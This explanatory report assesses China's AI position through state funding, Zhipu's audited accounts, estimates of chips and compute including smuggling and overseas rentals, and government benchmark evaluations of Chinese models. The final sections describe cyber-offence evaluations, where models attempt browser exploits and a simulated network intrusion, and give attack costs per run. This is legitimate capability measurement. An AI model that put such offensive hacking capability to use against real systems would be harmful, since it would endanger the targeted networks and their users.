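State investment isn't a sign that a company is technically strong when it receives the money. Beraja and colleagues found that companies backed by private funds had already produced about three times as much software before the investment as those backed by government funds. The government-backed companies later grew faster in percentage terms, but from a lower base, and they still produced less in total. The study counted software products and didn't measure their quality.

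### Why the two sums can't be combined

The $184 billion is Chinese state investment over more than 23 years, all of it made before the record year in which American private investment reached $285.9 billion. The ratio between them, about 1.6, is misleading because the two figures cover different kinds of investment over different lengths of time. Adding the $184 billion to China's $12.4 billion also mixes a total for many years with a total for one.

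Matching the periods makes the figures only partly comparable. Quid's data imply about $110 billion of private investment in Chinese AI companies from 2013 to 2023, so the state's contribution looks larger, but the two may partly overlap. The 4,115 companies with both government and private backers account for 52% of the government funds' AI portfolio. In a press release, a fund with state money looks like any other venture fund, so Quid could have recorded some of its deals as private. Excluding government money consistently would require tracing the owners of every Chinese fund, as Beraja and colleagues had to do.

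The US government also funds AI, with about $20.4 billion in federal contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Comparing this with the $184 billion would also be misleading, because a contract pays for work, while a guidance fund buys shares that it may later sell at a profit.

### Announced, committed and spent

A government announces a fund by naming a target size. Investors then commit money by signing a promise to pay, usually in instalments as the fund's managers ask for it. The money counts as spent only when it reaches a company. Years can pass between these steps, and some announced money never reaches a company.

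Even careful work can blur the difference between a fund's capital and the amount it has invested. Beraja and colleagues describe the $912 billion in one place as the funds' "total capital" and in another as the amount the funds had invested. If it is capital, some of it may not have been invested yet. The $184 billion is firmer because it comes from more than 20,000 individual transactions.

In March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies. That is 11 times the country's private AI investment that year, but little of it can have reached companies by December, and nobody outside the fund knows how much will go to AI. The same caution applies to American announcements. RAND compares Chinese companies' investment with OpenAI's Stargate project, which it puts at $100 billion to $500 billion, but Stargate was a plan for data centres to be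 built by 2029.

Money that passes through several funds can also be counted more than once. Suppose a provincial guidance fund puts 100 million yuan into a city fund, which puts 90 million into a robotics fund, which invests 80 million in a start-up. If each step is announced in its own press release, the announced amounts add up to 270 million yuan, but the start-up receives only 80 million. Counting only the last step avoids this, but if the robotics fund has other investors, an analyst must decide how much of the 80 million to credit to the province.

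Those other investors may also belong to the state. Chinese officials use the term "social capital" for the outside money in a guidance fund, and it frequently comes from state-owned companies and banks. An analyst who translates the term as "private capital" will overstate the private share. Loans that state banks pledge to AI can also overlap with fund totals, if a borrower uses the loan to buy into a fund.

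| Sum | What it counts | Period | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $285.9 billion (Stanford HAI) | Private funding rounds of American AI companies | 2025 | Mostly announced |
| $12.4 billion (Stanford HAI) | The same for Chinese companies | 2025 | Mostly announced |
| $184 billion (Beraja and colleagues) | Government funds' investments in companies matching AI keywords | 2000 to mid-2023 | Spent |
| $912 billion (Beraja and colleagues) | Government funds, all industries | To mid-2023 | Committed or spent |
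| $138 billion (Stanford HAI) | New Chinese state fund for AI and other technologies | From March 2025 | Announced |
| $420 billion (Congressional Research Service) | AI infrastructure of large American technology companies | 2025 | Spent, estimated |

### Zhipu's accounts

Audited accounts are much better evidence, because an outside accountant has checked them and the company risks penalties if they are false. Zhipu and its rival MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, giving outsiders their first look at the accounts of Chinese start-ups that specialise in large language models.

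Zhipu published its first annual results at the end of March. The accounting firm KPMG confirmed that the figures match the audited accounts but gave no assurance on the rest of the announcement, including Zhipu's claim to rank first in the world among developers of open models.

| Zhipu, million yuan | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 312.4 | 724.3 |
| Research and development | 2,195.4 | 3,180.4 |
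| Loss | 2,958.0 | 4,718.2 |
| Adjusted loss | 2,465.6 | 3,182.0 |
| Capital expenditure | 462.3 | 74.7 |
| Computing fees owed at year end | 269.5 | 727.3 |

Zhipu had about $105 million in revenue and spent more than four times as much on research. Nearly three-quarters of the revenue came from installing models on customers' own servers. The rest came from selling access to them over the internet. Those sales grew almost fourfold but earned a gross margin of only 19%.

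Outside forecasts of Zhipu's revenue had been close. China Daily (2026) reports that analysts expected 756 million yuan on average, about 4% above the actual figure. South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI revenue jumps 132% in first post-IPO report, missing estimates* (2026) led with that shortfall. The forecast of the loss looks much worse. It was 3.76 billion yuan, when the actual loss was 4.72 billion.

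Most of that second gap may be an accounting effect. Zhipu's early investors had the right to sell their shares back to the company, so Zhipu recorded their money as a debt that grew every year. That growth added 937 million yuan to the 2025 loss without using any cash, and the debt turned into ordinary shares when the company listed. Without this item, the loss is 3.78 billion yuan, almost exactly what the analysts had forecast, so they may have left it out. Comparing Zhipu's headline loss with MiniMax's could mislead if the two companies account for such rights differently.

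Analysts can use the same debt to check reported funding rounds. The debt rose by about 3.4 billion yuan in 2025, and subtracting the 937 million leaves roughly 2.46 billion yuan of new money, or about $350 million. The same method gives a total of 8.46 billion yuan for all years since 2022. Zhipu says it raised more than 8.36 billion before listing, so the method seems to work. An analyst could compare the result with a commercial database's entries for the company to see how many rounds the database missed or exaggerated.

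The accounts also show financing that no database of funding rounds would include. Zhipu had borrowed 690 million yuan from banks by the end of 2025 and could draw another 5.24 billion. A newspaper might report nearly six billion yuan of bank support, although Zhipu had used less than an eighth of it. The company was also in effect borrowing from its computing suppliers, whom it owed 727 million yuan, slightly more than its revenue for the year.

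Capital expenditure is the most misleading line in Zhipu's accounts for an outsider tracking its computing. It fell by 84% in 2025 because Zhipu switched from mainly leasing equipment, which counts as capital expenditure, to mostly buying computing as a service, which counts as a running cost. The drop therefore doesn't show that Zhipu cut back on computing. The company gives rising computing fees as one reason its research spending grew by 45%.

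Zhipu doesn't say in the announcement how much of that research spending went on computing, but its accounts can be used to calculate a minimum for non-staff costs. The company paid its 1,094 employees 1.36 billion yuan in total, including shares. Even if all of them had worked in research, at least 1.8 billion yuan (about $260 million) of the research spending went on other things. Most of that was probably computing, with some for data and equipment.

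### What the accounts leave out

These are totals for a year, so they don't show what any one model cost to train. The announcement also doesn't name the suppliers or give the number or type of chips behind the computing fees. Zhipu states that all its long-term assets are in China, but computing that it buys as a service isn't an asset, so the statement would still be true if Zhipu rented chips in Malaysia.

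State support is also hard to find. Accounting rules let a company subtract a grant from the cost it helps to pay, so a voucher that covers half of a 100 million yuan computing bill can appear as a bill for 50 million. An analyst who uses the reported fees to estimate the amount of computing will then get half the true figure. One visible benefit is the tax break for research, but it saves Zhipu nothing for now because the company has no profits to tax.

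Customers are mostly anonymous too. No single customer provided more than 10% of Zhipu's revenue in 2025, so the company probably doesn't depend on one ministry, but it could still depend on many small government contracts.

The companies that list are also a skewed sample, since start-ups usually go public because they need money. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish no comparable accounts. Alibaba and Tencent publish accounts, but their AI spending is mixed in with the costs of shopping sites, games and cloud services. ByteDance, probably one of the biggest spenders, isn't listed.

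## Estimating China's chips and computing power

Company accounts give outsiders a rough idea of what a developer spends on computing, but many Chinese developers can't get all the chips they would pay for. The number of chips they have limits how large a model they can train in a reasonable time. A training run that uses 100,000 chips for a month would take ten months on 10,000 chips, and by then a competitor would probably have released something better. Serving users takes chips too, so a company with a popular chatbot has fewer left for training. According to RAND, Chinese companies have to ration their chips, which limits how many jobs they can run at once and how large those jobs can be.

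Nobody publishes a full count of China's chips. Analysts estimate the total with a sum:

available compute = chips bought legally + smuggled chips + chips made in China + chips rented abroad − chips that have failed or sit idle

Analysts estimate China's total computing power by multiplying the number of each type of chip by its performance and adding the results. The fullest public attempt is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk published in spring 2026. It estimates that China has 2.8 million "H100-equivalents", with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

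### One unit for many chips

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. To convert another chip, analysts divide its peak number of 8-bit calculations per second by the H100's. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules, is about 0.15 H100e. China's roughly 1.5 million H20s therefore count as only 224,000 H100e.

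The unit suits training better than serving users, which depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for serving. Counting each H20 as one H100 for that purpose, with nothing else changed, would raise ChinaTalk's total from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a new index, published in November 2026, that accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

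### Chips bought legally

Legal purchases are the easiest part of the total to estimate, because the sellers, mainly Nvidia and AMD, are listed companies that report their revenue. Analysts divide that revenue by a likely price per chip. Epoch AI estimates China's H20 imports at almost $18 billion, which for 1.5 million chips implies about $12,000 each. If the real price had been $13,000, the same money would have bought only about 1.4 million chips.

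ChinaTalk estimates China's legal chip purchases since 2020 at about 460,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the uncertainty concerns the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the first export controls in October 2022, so analysts have to estimate how many went to China. They don't have to do this for Nvidia's later models, which were made for the Chinese market.

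The total excludes the H200, which does about as much arithmetic as an H100. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, called H200 exports to China "minimal". His department had approved roughly 880,000 of the chips by May, close to the ceiling of one million that *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, 2026) had estimated for the new licensing rule. Delivering them all would have added at least 880,000 H100e, nearly twice what China had bought legally since 2020.

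Later news mostly supports Kessler. The Straits Times has reported that Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China despite the approvals, and Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) quotes the company as saying its outlook assumes no revenue from data-centre chips in China. But a forecast doesn't show what Nvidia has already delivered. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026, so even a billion dollars of H200 sales to China would have been less than 1% of that.

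### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) examines smuggling by looking at chips that disappear from legitimate supply chains and at chips on sale in China. It lists a dozen alleged disappearances from 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power.

In the larger case, US prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, in March 2026 with conspiring to ship $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Epoch AI counts this as about 141,000 H100e but assumes that between half and all of the servers reached China. It reads the indictment as explicitly claiming that $510 million of servers arrived in April and May 2025. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) gives $150 million for the same two months.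 One of these figures probably has two digits swapped, so anyone relying on either should check the indictment.

The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Press investigators found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, in a warehouse, or in a building that Nvidia didn't check, so Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. C4ADS (2026) adds that Megaspeed's beneficial owners may have ties to China. C4ADS thinks its own count of diverted chips is too low, because it searched only six months of government records and counted only chips that documents mention explicitly.

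The hardest number to choose is the share of smuggling that anyone has noticed. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 H100 equivalents of the alleged smuggling really happened, and that was a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be 520,000. It would be 1.3 million if the share were 10%, and about 160,000 if it were 80%. Epoch AI admits that the evidence doesn't allow it to choose between the extremes.

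To estimate sales inside China, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells in a year, a method it borrows from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers and roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each. Multiplying the low ends gives under 8,000 chips, and the high ends give 1.8 million. The seller counts come from newspaper reporters who found 70 to 100 shops or distributors and spoke to a minority of them. Several sellers may have been offering the same chips.

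Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's estimate is 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Both build on the CNAS work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk also raised its median for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 after a single indictment, in the Super Micro case, became public.

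Customs data provide evidence on chip smuggling that doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have more reason to hide a cargo from Malaysian officials than from Chinese ones, because selling these chips isn't illegal in China. At the Super Micro case's price per H100e, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of the gap may be the same chips as in the court cases, and some may be ordinary servers, since two countries' trade records rarely match exactly.

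Customs data can also be suspicious but inconclusive. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached almost $1.9 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier. Malaysia was building many data centres of its own at the time, so the surge alone doesn't show that the computers went on to China.

### Chips made in China

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have made chips with the computing power of about 904,000 Nvidia H100s, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei's Ascend chips account for 78% of that, and nine smaller makers, led by Alibaba's chip unit, account for the rest. Some of the smaller companies plan to list their shares, and their prospectuses should give better figures. Huawei isn't listed, so outsiders have to estimate its production from the inputs it needs to make chips.

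That led to a public dispute in 2025, when Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while private analysts estimated several times more. Analysts can reach a high figure by starting from the factories of SMIC, Huawei's main Chinese manufacturer. A factory prints many dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, on each round wafer. If SMIC gave Huawei 20,000 wafers a month, each with 80 dies, half of them usable, Huawei would get 800,000 good dies a month. Its best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so that would be enough for 4.8 million chips a year. SemiAnalysis calculated an even higher capacity, tens of millions of dies a year, if SMIC made nothing else on its advanced lines.

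Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, four times Kessler's maximum but far below what the wafer arithmetic allows. That arithmetic leaves out high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit next to the dies, which China could barely make. A teardown of a 910C found dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts, and it used up much of that stock in 2025. Kessler's number was much too low, but Epoch's estimate is weak evidence of how many chips Chinese factories could make without foreign parts.

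Teardowns, such as those by the now-blacklisted TechInsights, identify parts by their structure and markings. They can show who made the parts, but not how many chips Huawei sold or whether other batches used the same suppliers.

For 2026, Epoch AI starts from the memory available and estimates how many chips each source could supply:

| Huawei chip | Likely memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
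| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These add up to 1.5 million chips, or about 880,000 H100e. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number of chips. Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate of only 62,000 to 160,000 "B300-equivalents", a unit based on a newer Nvidia chip. Even if each B300 counts as 3.4 H100s, a generous conversion, this estimate comes to 210,000 to 540,000 H100e. The highest estimate for one company in one year is therefore about four times the lowest.

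Relying on chips' performance on paper is another problem. ChinaTalk counts a 910C as 77% of an H100, but the Council on Foreign Relations reports that DeepSeek's researchers put it at 60%. At that rate, the 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's total would equal 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000.

### Computing rented abroad

ChinaTalk's median estimate of the computing power that Chinese companies use in foreign data centres is 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is the largest of the four terms. The newsletter starts with known sites, such as a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves the American company Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It then adds ranges for other countries and a multiplier for undiscovered sites, which is a guess, like the detection rate for smuggling.

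The supply of rentable chips sets a ceiling on the figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. At ChinaTalk's median estimate, Chinese companies would be using roughly 11% of that supply, and at its high estimate, 20%. Both shares are plausible, so the ceiling doesn't narrow the range. ChinaTalk also asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

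Renting computing power has left few official records because it needed no export licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules. The rule that BIS (2026) announced in November would require a licence to rent out more than a certain amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives 330 chips. The figures are probably consistent, because VOA is counting more advanced chips.

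Foreign operators that already serve Chinese companies would have to apply for a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect. Their applications could give Washington its first real count of remote use, though the files would probably be as confidential as those on the H200. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS gave no figure for remote use.

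### Looking at the buildings

Large data centres are hard to hide, so analysts can also count them. Epoch AI measures their cooling equipment in satellite images and calculates how much electricity each site can use, since nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Dividing the portion used by computing equipment by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. In June 2025, images of the first building showed coloured smears on some cooling fans, which suggest they were spinning. By March 2026 a second building had its cooling towers, but no water vapour rose from them and a crane still stood over the roof, so the analysts didn't count it as running. In May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside. A third building followed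 in August, bringing the site to an estimated 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100 equivalents.

The images are good evidence that the buildings are in use, but they can't show the chips inside. The estimate assumes that the chips are mostly 910Bs and 910Cs and that about 76% of the racks are full, a figure reported for the surrounding area. If every rack were full, the estimate would be about 107,000 H100e. If Huawei had filled the buildings with more efficient Nvidia chips, the same cooling could support much more computing. The method would miss small clusters in ordinary office buildings, where smuggled chips could easily end up.

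Coverage of China is also thin. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because the data include only verified systems, and they leave China out of their chart of planned clusters.

Tenders help find sites that the images miss. *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (Wu, 2026) counts 158 data-centre projects with winning bids above 100 million yuan each in the first seven months of 2026, worth more than 113 billion yuan in total. A tender can list the buyer, the price and sometimes the hardware, but it is a poor guide to what is running. Of the intelligent-computing projects in the first three quarters, only 13.6% were operating, and 71.6% were still in planning and preparation.

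China also publishes an official total, which Wu gives as 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing capacity" in June 2026. An EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. Wu doesn't say whether the total counts 16-bit or 8-bit calculations. An H100 does about a million billion 16-bit calculations per second, so the total is about 2.2 million H100e if it counts those, and half that if it counts 8-bit ones.

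### Adding up the estimates

The table gives the lowest and highest estimates for each term, in thousands of H100e. Nearly all the figures are ChinaTalk's, but the highest smuggling figure is Epoch AI's. The figures for legal purchases exclude the H200.

| Term | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 395 | 463 | 570 | 175 |
| Smuggled | 194 | 452 | 1,600 | 1,406 |
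| Made in China | 560 | 904 | 1,100 | 540 |
| Rented abroad | 600 | 1,026 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| **Total** | **1,749** | **2,845** | **5,070** | **3,321** |

The highest estimate of China's total computing power is almost three times the lowest. Smuggling accounts for 42% of the gap and renting computing power abroad for another 36%. With ChinaTalk's upper figure for smuggling, renting would account for slightly more than smuggling, so there is little point in arguing over which contributes more. Better data on Huawei would barely narrow the gap.

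ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million appears to come from adding the low ends of the four ranges together, and then the high ends. If so, it is too wide for a 90% range, because all four quantities are unlikely to be at their lowest, or their highest, at once. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives 2.2 million to 4 million. The total could also count some chips twice. For example, one analyst could count chips that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia as smuggled, while another counts them as rented to Chinese customers.

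The middle estimates for chips inside China, excluding rented ones, add up to about 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of around 2 million. The official total is similar if it counts 16-bit calculations. This agreement is reasonably reassuring, although ChinaTalk uses some of Epoch AI's data and the official figure is several months newer. ChinaTalk's other check, a separate estimate of how much computing China's models need, also came to about 2.8 million, but the newsletter claims only to be right within an order of magnitude.

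These totals are already out of date. Huawei's production in 2026 could add between 210,000 and 880,000 H100e, though ChinaTalk may already have counted a small part of this. The H200 licences could add between almost nothing and another 880,000 H100e.

### Broken and idle chips

ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have burned out, and nobody seems to have a good figure for them. Idle time is just as uncertain. If a tenth of the 2.8 million H100e had failed and the rest stood idle a third of the time, China would have the equivalent of about 1.7 million running constantly. Those two rates are invented, but they show that the deduction for failed and idle chips could be larger than the entire estimate for legal purchases.

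American companies have broken and idle chips too, so a comparison between the countries should deduct them for both or for neither. The share may be higher in China. RAND criticises China's allocation of AI chips to companies as inefficient, and Nvidia wouldn't repair a large cluster of smuggled chips. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, which makes it harder to keep its chips busy.

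### Who uses the chips, and where

A national total doesn't show which laboratories use the chips. Even the better data on owners don't settle this, because most leading developers don't own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out. In China, telecom operators won more than half of the large data-centre tenders in Wu's count, and the notices don't list the operators' customers. The number of chips DeepSeek can use is disputed for much the same reason.

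Developers' own documents add little information about the chips they use. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, searched for evidence of the hardware used for leading models and found none for at least 40% of them. Zhipu was the only notable laboratory whose training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips, although the press has widely reported that DeepSeek trains on them too.

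The grouping of chips also matters, because training a very large model requires many chips working closely together. A cluster of 100,000 chips in one place can train models that the same number spread across 50 cities can't. Horinger, which took almost three years to reach its present size, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

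The total also doesn't measure how much training Chinese companies do abroad. According to ChinaTalk, they probably can't use rented chips for large-scale training because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is doubtful because the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with each other, inside the data centre. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the results home. A reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data are the bigger obstacle. If so, companies could still train abroad on public text, and outsiders couldn't tell the finished model from one trained in China.

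## Testing released models and inferring what is held back

A finished model is the only product of this computing that outsiders can examine directly. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who doubts a tester's results can repeat the test. Zhipu's accounts show that it spent 3.2 billion yuan on research in 2025, but outsiders have to test its GLM models to learn what that spending produced.

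Testing also corrects first impressions. In June 2026 Zhipu, now Z.ai, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), it won praise in Silicon Valley within days for matching Opus 4.8, a leading model from the American company Anthropic, at tasks that a model carries out on its own. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, then ran both models on an unpublished programming test, on which Opus 4.8 scored 61% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%.

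### How an evaluation works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The tester loads the model onto a server, sends it the tasks and usually has a program mark the answers. Some benchmarks are ordinary exams, such as GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that specialists can answer and most other people can't.

Other benchmarks require the model to carry out tasks. To run them, the tester needs a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands on a computer, read the results and try again until it finishes or uses up its budget of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. In SWE-Bench Verified, the model has to repair 489 real faults in public software projects. In PortBench, the unpublished test on which GLM-5.2 did badly, it has to rewrite a program in another programming language, and hidden checks measure how much of the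 new version works.

CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method from school testing, item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results. The formula is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The published scale is stretched so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave that model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds on any task. If GPT-5.5 solves a task four times out of five, DeepSeek's model should solve it a little more than once in five.

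A single ability score hides differences between subjects, because a model that is excellent at maths and poor at hacking gets a score in between.

### What can bias the score

A model can score badly because the tester set it up badly. For maths problems, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai that tells GLM-5.2 how to lay out its answer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, which is more than the difference between GLM-5.2 and the best American models on the same problems. Scaffolds and budgets also affect scores, which is probably why CAISI's results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'. A Chinese model's score from one tester is therefore not comparable with an American model's score from another.

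Refusals can also look like inability, because a model that declines a hacking task scores zero, just like one that can't do it. CAISI therefore tested the strongest American models with their outer safety filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

Contamination biases scores upward. Developers train on internet text that includes many public benchmarks and their answers, and they may also tune a model to do well on famous tests. The V4 Pro report shows how much this could matter. DeepSeek's model was about level with the two-month-old Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but about level with the eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results.

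| Benchmark | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME (maths) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (programming) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly not | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek's model falls well behind on the unpublished tests, which contamination would explain. But it also falls behind on the public hacking exercises. Another explanation is that the science and maths tests have become so easy that they no longer separate good models from very good ones. Both explanations are probably true, and either way the easy public tests make the weaker model look better than it is.

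*How far behind are open models*, by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares public and private tests across many models and finds that the public ones understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data, and those companies may serve a degraded copy.

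Hosted copies differ mainly because running a large model is expensive. A host can save money by storing each weight less precisely, usually in 8 bits instead of 16 (quantisation). CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented servers. It used the 8-bit version because Z.ai appears to serve that one. CAISI then checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. Every tester should do this, although a science benchmark won't necessarily reveal a fault that appears only in long programming tasks.

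### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI reported that the gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1.

In November, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 (CAISI, 2025). It solved 56% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 63% for GPT-5, and 40% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, where GPT-5 solved 74%. In one maths competition it scored 93% and GPT-5 scored 92%.

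The V4 Pro report followed in May 2026, with its estimate of an eight-month lag, and the GLM-5.2 report in July. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. That lag is two months shorter than DeepSeek's, but the mix of tests had changed. Abstract puzzles made up a fifth of the weight in the May report, and DeepSeek's model scored 33 points below GPT-5.5 on them, but the July report lists none. On PortBench, which both reports used, GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek's model.

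CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, looking only at hacking, before Moonshot had published the weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the newest American models did significantly better than either.

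The most serious attack on that test lets the intruder run any command on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, and the best American models did on about 20. GLM-5.2 had scored 21% on the same benchmark in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, so a difference of two or three points between models shouldn't count for much.

CAISI may be politically slanted. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and its first report came with a statement from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". In September 2025 it found that a comparable American model was cheaper to use than DeepSeek's best. But CAISI has since published findings that favor Chinese models. In May 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world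 at its release. The British results, which come from a different government, support CAISI's findings on capability.

### Four to seven months, on hacking

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2 performed like the best American models released four months before it, and V4-Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

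The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best American model for hacking even when it was released. UK AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore leaves out its worst result for DeepSeek, a lag of more than seven months. But UK AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

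The range of 4 to 7 months is lower than the 6 to 10 months UK AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI thinks the new figures may slightly underrate the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. It also says readers can't apply the result to other abilities, so the range is not a measure of China's overall lag in AI.

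UK AISI also avoided predicting whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made in April 2026. The joint test of K3 gave a partial answer within days. K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Comparing models at equal token budgets leaves out price, which matters to an attacker. UK AISI estimates that one full run of the network attack cost about $85 with the American model Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the Chinese model V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

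### Turning scores into months

Capability lag, the time one group takes to match another's score, is not easy to measure because laboratories release models in steps, so a Chinese score usually falls between two American ones. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare the Chinese score with the next American score above it, the next one below it, or a line drawn through all the American scores.

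Suppose the best American model scored 140 in January and 150 in June, and a Chinese model scores 146 in October. The lag is four months if measured from the June model and nine if measured from the January model. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 146 in April, which gives a lag of six months. The newsletter prefers this last method, and CAISI also uses a line.

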